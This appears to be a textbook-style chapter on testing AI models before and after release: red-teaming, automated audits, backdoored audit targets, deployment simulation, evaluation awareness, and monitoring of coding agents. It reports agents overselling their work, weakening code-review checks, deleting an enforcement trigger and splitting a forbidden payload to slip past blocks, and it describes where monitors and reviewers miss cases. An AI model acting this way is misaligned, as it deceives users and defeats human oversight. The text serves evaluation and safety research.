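A developer preparing to release a model needs different tests to find out how badly it can fail when someone tries to make it fail and how often it will fail in ordinary use. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking difficult prompts about harassment, 21% of its replies broke the company's rules. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic after release, about 63 replies in 100,000 did, a rate more than 300 times lower. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report both figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

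The difficult prompts also came from real conversations, but OpenAI chose them because its existing models handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) therefore describes the error rates on them as unrepresentative of average traffic. The prompts are still useful for checking whether a new model has fixed known weaknesses.

### Red-teaming by people and by models

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail. Human testers can follow up an odd answer or invent a new kind of attack, but they can hold only a limited number of conversations. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes the prompts, reads the replies and adjusts its approach, so a developer can run many more attacks.

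OpenAI used both methods before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Some of its tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so the results on those prompts give some evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails, but the examples came from the same collection as the training data, so that test couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

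A fixed set of jailbreaks can also exaggerate progress. The attackers wrote Astra's set to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it.

Real attackers can keep trying, so OpenAI also reports a worst-case score for a budget of n attempts, which counts the model as successful only if it resists all n. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, then

chance of resisting all n attempts = (1 − p)ⁿ

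OpenAI says the average rate of resisting prompt injections in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. At those rates, the chance of resisting all of 100 independent attempts would rise from 2% to 81%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

### Petri, an automated auditing tool

Petri is an open-source tool that tests models for a wider range of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and the current version is Petri 3.0.

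A tester using Petri starts with a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model turns it into a conversation, playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls by the target model. A judge model then scores each transcript, and people can read the most worrying ones. The auditor can change direction based on what the target does, whereas the cheating benchmarks described earlier have fixed tasks.

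Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run with 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each target. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary.

#### Finding planted behaviours

Researchers can validate an auditing tool on models whose faults they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) stated their approach in *AuditBench*. They used different combinations of training methods to produce 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and any correct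 guess counted as success.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone and 30.9% when it could also read transcripts from Petri. With Petri, the agent more often noticed that a model deferred too much to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri) but less often found a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60). The best tools raised success to between 52% and 58% by using another model to generate many varied prompts in unusual formats, such as raw text for the target to continue.

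A separate agent had to interpret the transcripts, so this experiment doesn't measure Petri's own recall. The experiment also used the first version of Petri with its default seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. A clean result from the default seeds alone is therefore not evidence about behaviours they don't cover.

#### Making audits look real

The auditor's invented details can reveal that a conversation is a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a model judge one audit transcript and one real coding session and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time. The judge chose Petri's audits 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with.

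Making the test conversations more realistic didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked its tasks. This result is preliminary, since a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a conversation is real. In a scenario where the target model could prevent its own shutdown, the added material did little to increase realism, because the situation itself looked like a test.

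Realism can make an audit less effective at provoking misbehaviour. Petri 2.0 has a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic also revised the seed instructions. These changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, some target models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the opportunities that the auditor had hidden among ordinary details.

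### How deployment simulation works

A developer can't use Petri's scores to predict how many ordinary conversations will go wrong. OpenAI's deployment simulation is meant to forecast this by replaying real conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message, called the prefix, and discard the rest.
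2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze a grader (a model judge with a fixed prompt) for each category. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Freezing the graders stops the developer from changing the definition of a failure after seeing the results, but it doesn't make that definition right. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast may match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

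The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses.

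### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of them, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
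| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the releases studied was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A forecast with this much error can distinguish a behaviour that affects 10 replies in 100,000 from one that affects 100, but it can't reliably detect a 20% rise.

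The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). The test with difficult prompts was correct in 7 (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be correct in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the rest were retrospective.

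#### Comparison with assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. To compare forecasts, Williams and colleagues used a score that is worse when a forecast makes the observed number of failures less likely:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies out of N. A lower score is better. Simulation scored lower than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p-value 0.66).

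A few common behaviours largely determined this result. If fabricated facts were left out, simulation would have had the better average, and if lying about tools were left out, it would have done much worse. Simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and selecting the categories that did change puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage.

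The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their predictions in March 2026, then improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts were not significantly better than either the no-change forecast or the one based on difficult prompts. The April forecasts beat the one based on difficult prompts, with a p-value of 0.006. The researchers then found an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts, and correcting it narrowed simulation's lead and raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmation.

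### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its browser tool as a calculator, for example to work out a simple sum, while acting as though it had performed a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. Training could produce this behavior if it rewarded the model for using the search tool without checking what it searched for.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single retrospective success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

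The simulation then forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became about three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This separates the total error into two factors:

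forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate in replay of own conversations) × (rate in replay of own conversations / actual rate)

The first factor is prefix error, which arises because people talk to the new model about different things or in different ways. The second is environment error, which arises because the simulation doesn't reproduce the software and tools the model uses once deployed. The two errors can partly cancel each other out.

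With a perfect environment, the error in any category would have been at most about 2.5-fold. Environment error must therefore account for at least an eightfold underestimate of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT used, which they say they have since fixed.

Prefix error may be harder to remove. A statistical drift test can detect a change in conversations only after people start using the new model. Rates also often varied more within a single model's period of use than from one model to the next, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this. The researchers now think that using only the most recent conversations might work better than sampling from a long period.

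### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents because their tools act on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model invent the tool results.

This simulator can use the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. If the new agent runs a command that the old agent ran, the simulator can return the same result. It can also run commands on the copied code.

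Williams and colleagues tested a simulator on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. A model judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of a run and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so a different one might still notice flaws.

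Replaying GPT-5.4's own runs produced misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories, but the study doesn't compare this prediction with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. OpenAI has since used the method to simulate more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

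### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't usually obtain a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had shared their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five newer OpenAI models.

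For the three models that Williams and colleagues also studied, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, predictions based on WildChat were correct about which of two models would misbehave more. Replaying WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the right rate, although the original conversations contained no such behaviour.

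Individual estimates can be much less accurate. Across all five models, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate in use. An outsider's estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could therefore mean a true rate from about 1 to 110. The errors were largest for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, because most WildChat conversations are short and don't involve tools.

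Outsiders also rarely see a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The increase was largest for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without the chain of thought.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as invented facts. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

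### Evaluation awareness as a shift between test and use

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Evaluation awareness can make testing a case of distribution shift, because test prompts contain clues that are rare in real use and the model may respond to them.

Williams and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. They also used monitors to search its chain of thought for explicit reasoning that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

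| | Classified as a test | Reasoning about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The model relied heavily on simple clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it classified as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

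Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99.5% of test prompts and mistakes about 5% of real conversations for tests, testers will measure a deception rate of 0.005%, while the rate in use will be about 0.95%. Testing with replayed conversations would give almost exactly the rate in use. This is a worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

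The comparison also leaves out one possible clue, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A new model would see earlier replies written by its predecessor and might notice that they aren't its own.

#### Metagaming

A model can metagame without deciding whether it is being tested. For example, it might obey an instruction not to run code because a monitor could see the tool call. If it behaves well only for that reason, it may behave badly after deployment when it thinks nobody is watching.

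OpenAI found that metagaming increased while it was using reinforcement learning to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of samples in which the model explicitly recognized an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that stage and release. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had merely learned to stop writing about oversight.

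In an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

#### The BrowseComp corrections

A model may also look up a test's answers instead of working them out. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, where some pages may contain the benchmark's answers. In March 2026, Anthropic published a report on evaluation awareness in BrowseComp and corrected its models' scores after improving its detection of cheating.

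Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists nine additional "unintended solutions" in the single-agent version of the test. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. In the version where several Claude Opus 4.6 agents work together, Anthropic found 11 such solutions, blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

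Rerunning the problems gives a better estimate of ability than marking every suspicious answer wrong, because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the problem anyway. But we can't tell from the corrected scores how many solutions began with the model recognising the benchmark.

### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation can only find failures that occur in its sample. If a failure occurs independently with probability q in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in N conversations is

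1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−qN)

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of containing at least one instance. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures each day.

An audit may not recognise a failure that appears only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, auditing the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. For behaviours that already have a grader, OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages.

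Testers can study rarer failures by oversampling situations where they are likely, then correcting for how rare those situations are. Suppose a model deletes the wrong files in 1% of conversations about clearing out old backups, and 1 in 100,000 conversations is about that task. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million, but 10,000 staged or selected conversations of this kind would produce about 100 failures. The developer can estimate how common the situation is by searching old conversations, without generating any new replies.

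This works only for dangerous situations that someone has thought to look for. If the same failure occurs in other conversations, the estimate will be too low. Old conversations are also a poor guide when a new model comes with a tool that nobody has used before, so red-teamers have to invent situations in which it could go wrong.

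## Observation of AI agents in real use

Reviewing agents' real work can reveal failures that red-teamers didn't think to stage, but reviewers see only what someone recorded.

Outside researchers depend mostly on programmers who make their sessions public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from people who installed a logging tool and chose to publish the results. The tool saves the conversation and the agent's tool calls, and records who wrote each line of code that the programmer committed (saved to the project's history). The collection now has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. About 69% of it comes from Anthropic's Claude Code.

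Language models labelled these sessions, after the researchers had compared several models with human experts. According to the labels, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. In an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, with 6,000 sessions, the combined share was 44%. The share of agent-written code that ended up in commits was 44% in that release and 59% in the current one. The current release is larger and covers more people and projects, so these differences don't show that agents changed.

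Volunteers may also leave out their worst sessions. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned, went unrecorded and deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

### How Transluce judged 8,600 sessions

In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported on 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own use of coding agents. Its researchers read individual sessions and chose to measure two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling is when an agent makes its work seem more complete or better checked than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion is when an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by skipping a required code review.

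To write the judge's criteria, the researchers gave Claude Fable a rough description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts. Fable drafted detailed criteria, which the researchers edited by hand. They tried these on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of their own. After several rounds of changes, they had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case against every severe verdict, arguing that the behaviour hadn't occurred, and then decide whether the verdict should stand. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the criteria again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

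For overselling, the judge lists what the agent told the user and looks for evidence in the tool results and the agent's reasoning. A claim counts as overselling if the evidence contradicts it, or if the agent said it had verified something that it never checked. A caveat excuses the claim only if it identifies the specific gap. For monitor evasion, the judge identifies a check that applied to the work, looks for an action that weakened that check, and decides whether the user knowingly approved the action. Both behaviours still count if the agent later apologises or repairs the problem.

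A case is severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In a severe case of overselling, a faulty tool returned blank answers to 16 questions meant for the user. The agent made up an answer to each and saved them in a file of decisions that other agents would treat as final. In a severe case of evasion, an agent removed the rule requiring code review before changes join the project's main version, merged its own changes, and then restored the rule. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. Another case counted as evasion but was not severe: an agent skipped automatic checks on a side branch that a person would still review before merging.

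The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. These figures may be too low. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only cases already marked severe, so it could remove false alarms but not find missed cases. The judge also had to treat uncertain cases as not severe, and the researchers found lies by omission hard to detect.

The evasion rate also depends heavily on who contributed sessions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1%. But many sessions had no check to evade, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher than 1.9%.

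This is also why Transluce warns against using its results to compare models. Each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Suppose two models both evade a check in 10% of the sessions that have one. If half of the first model's sessions have a check but only a twentieth of the second's do, their measured rates across all sessions will be 5% and 0.5%. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same tasks.

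The transcripts also give some idea of why agents evade checks. Agents often described skipping a check as pragmatic, especially for changes they considered small. Many said the failing tests concerned unrelated or older faults, but they seldom confirmed this. Written project rules didn't reliably prevent evasion. In one project, a coordinating agent's instructions told it not to write code itself, and an automatic block enforced this, but the agent deleted the block's trigger.

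### Counting what developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and counts misalignment only when a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted possible episodes of misalignment, with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded 46% of them, often because the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction or the evidence wasn't in the log.

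This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. To estimate how many episodes the model had missed, they also rated 30 sessions on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the model had found every episode. The average was 1.77. This rating measures only how well the model found objections in the log, not how many failures developers never mentioned.

The most common problem was breaking an explicit instruction, in 38% of episodes. Agents misread the developer's intent in 27%, misreported their own work in 23% and wrote faulty code in 18%. (An episode could have more than one label.)

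The two definitions overlap only partly:

| What happens | Transluce | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent falsely says the tests passed, and the developer complains | Counted | Counted |
| Agent falsely says the tests passed, and nobody notices | Counted | Missed |
| Agent skips a required review, and the developer says nothing | Counted | Missed |
| Agent builds endless scrolling, and the developer explains that they wanted numbered pages | Not counted | Counted |
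| Agent hands over faulty code without overselling it, and the developer quietly fixes it | Not counted | Missed |

Transluce's definition can include successful deception, while Tang and colleagues' definition can include honest misunderstandings. Tang and colleagues found about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions, ten times Transluce's rate of severe overselling. The figures are compatible because Transluce's rate excludes milder cases and counts each session only once.

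Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly when an agent exceeded its explicit authority. These severity figures are approximate, because the model's labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample of 100. They also exclude any damage that nobody had noticed by the end of the session.

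Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The second figure was likely to be high because the definition usually excludes mistakes that an agent corrects before anyone objects.

The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share of the remaining episodes, though they may not have become more frequent. Users may have objected less because agents improved or because users became less careful. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Developers kept more of the agent's code in these sessions, but an automatic scanner found that the code introduced about 3.8 times as many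 security weaknesses per line as code written by people, and counting objections misses any weaknesses that developers don't notice.

Developers also objected more often when they used agents in a code editor (0.132 times per message) than from the command line (0.051 times). But when command-line agents caused damage, it more often reached beyond the code, for example to a live website. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups also used different agents for different tasks.

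### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

A company can record its employees' agent sessions without relying on volunteers. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system covered all but 0.1% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the gaps were mainly in custom or local setups.

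The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool results. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and severity level to any suspicious behaviour and alerts the staff responsible. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system has said that other monitors, including older models, also review each run. This offers some protection if a model overlooks misbehaviour by a copy of itself.

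No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own goal. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, which OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed. Many of these sessions were red-teaming. One agent, blocked by an "Access is denied" error, tried to disguise suspicious content and to build a forbidden payload in small steps that would each look harmless. It eventually found a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its own prompt had encouraged the behaviour. Changing the prompt made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

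If "tens of millions" means between 10 million and 100 million, then 1,000 alerts is one alert per 10,000 to 100,000 runs. Transluce's rate of severe monitor evasion, applied to 10 million runs, would give 190,000 cases. The difference may arise because OpenAI's agents behave better or do different work, because its monitor misses more, or because its moderate level excludes much of what Transluce calls severe. The alert count isn't an estimate of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because any of these explanations could account for it.

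#### Why the number of misses is unknown

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This would be good evidence of high recall if the reported incidents were a random sample of all incidents. For example, catching 30 out of 30 randomly sampled incidents would give 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%.

Employees mostly report the incidents they notice, so testing a monitor against their reports can overstate its recall. Suppose a monitor catches all 40 obvious incidents and 20 of the 60 subtle ones, a recall of 60%. If employees report ten incidents, all of them obvious, the monitor will have caught all ten and its measured recall will be 100%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes the same objection.

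The monitor also performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test was easier than real use in several respects. IT Brief UK reports that the company can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended work. Reading random unflagged sessions wouldn't help much because serious cases are so rare, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

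### Later accounts and Anthropic's figures

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI responded to a more recent alert. In September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. By then, the monitor must have been examining work before it was finished, at least in this setting. Flagging the behaviour sooner would have saved at most 15 minutes, while deciding sooner to stop the run could have saved more than two hours.

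According to the same report, OpenAI claims to monitor its frontier models in "most" deployment settings. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A high coverage figure for one kind of traffic therefore doesn't show that the company monitors every agent.

Anthropic has published figures on its staged review of transcripts, covering only its most-used internal platform. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other models then filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or one in every 2,000 flagged. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most 0.0001% of all transcripts. Reviews almost always happen within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

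Reading so few flags may be sensible, since most are probably false. But a filter could discard half of the genuine cases without changing the number of flags or the reviewers' workload.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's agent monitors and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The findings do not show how often Anthropic's agents would find or use these weaknesses. When GovAI published its study, it knew of no AI company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had released information about its monitoring of completed sessions.

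### Testing the chain from flag to response

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. GovAI found that Anthropic reports how many of these attacks its monitors flag, but not how many pass through the later filters to a person. It recommends that companies report four things:

1. The share of agent activity they monitor in each kind of deployment.
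2. The share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer.
3. The share of those attacks that the reviewer escalates.
4. The time from an attack to its detection.

It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble those a real agent might attempt, because otherwise the second and third measures provide little information about real use.

A complete test would add the response. The overall success rate is then

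share stopped = coverage × share flagged × share reaching a reviewer × share escalated × share stopped in time

where each share after the first counts only attacks that passed the previous step. Suppose a company monitors 99% of activity and its monitor flags 90% of attacks. The filters pass on 60% of those, reviewers escalate 80% of what they see, and staff stop 75% of the escalated attacks before they do harm. The company could truthfully report 99% coverage and 90% recall, but it would stop only 32% of attacks. In this example, improving the monitor's recall to 100% would raise that to only 36%, while a perfect filter would raise it to 53%.

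Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among agents' real work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They note that US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has planted failures in real trajectories to test monitors at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but we know of no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summaries and human review, and OpenAI has listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

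Planted flaws would also take up reviewers' time. A company that planted 100 could measure a miss rate of 20% to within about eight percentage points. If ten of the 50 cases its reviewers read each week were planted, the test would take ten weeks and use a fifth of their capacity. The measured miss rate could still be too low, because reviewers who suspect a test may check more carefully.

A test in a quiet week may also be a poor guide to an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read them. They could work faster in an emergency, and many flags would probably concern the same behaviour, but the company needs to plan for this beforehand. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, there was so much material that they had to delegate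 much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

When review happens after the fact, an agent finishes its action before anyone judges it. If a monitor waits until a six-hour session ends and then takes 30 minutes to review it, it may flag an action from the first minute almost six and a half hours late. That delay may be acceptable for a misleading progress report or a bad change on a side branch, but not for a deleted database.

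A blocking monitor checks each action before it takes effect. It can prevent irreversible damage, but its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. SWE-chat sessions average about 110 tool calls, so a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate per call would stop legitimate work about once per session. If each check took two seconds, the monitor would also add nearly four minutes of waiting. Reviewing the transcript after the session takes only one pass, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time without delaying the agent.

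Pistillo and colleagues report that agents keep looking for workarounds after an action is blocked, and that stricter blocking would probably slow down legitimate work. The OpenAI agent that split a forbidden payload into harmless-looking steps shows why a monitor may also need to see earlier actions. Overselling is even harder to block, because the false claim may be in the final message and the monitor must compare it with everything the agent did.

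A developer can therefore combine the two methods, blocking a short list of hard-to-undo actions pending approval and reviewing the rest afterwards. The list could include deleting data, publishing a release, or changing the rules that protect a project's main version. Transluce's severe example and most of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in Tang and colleagues' data involved an agent exceeding its authority, so requiring approval for the listed actions could have prevented some of the worst cases.

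Approval prompts ask the user to decide before an agent acts. Users know better than a monitor what they want, but they may be away from the computer or approve without reading. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing this waiting would make the sessions five times as fast, which gives companies a strong reason to use fewer prompts. However, the 80% may include time spent waiting for new instructions as well as for approval.

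People may also defer to the agent when they do answer. In an Anthropic trial that the same report describes, people chose the option 86% of the time when their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour it. These were research decisions, and some people would have chosen the same option anyway. The result is still a reason to test whether users reject bad requests instead of counting every approval as human oversight.

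Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review replace some approval prompts with automatic checks. These checks can block only what someone has defined as risky, and users can change the categories or add exceptions. The companies caution that such classifiers don't guarantee security.

Both kinds of monitoring raise privacy problems, because a monitor that reads an agent's full context also reads the user's messages and any confidential files the agent opened. OpenAI limits human access by showing staff only the sessions the monitor flags. A blocking monitor could delete what it reads as soon as it has allowed or blocked an action. To review sessions afterward, the company has to keep records until the review is finished, and longer if it wants to investigate incidents the monitor missed.

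## Field studies of predictive models in hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to study deployed predictive models because they record whether patients die, enter intensive care or develop an infection. Researchers at other hospitals can also test the same model on their own patients.

Most of these studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can have a high AUROC and still predict risks that are far too high or too low.

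### A pneumonia classifier that could recognise the hospital

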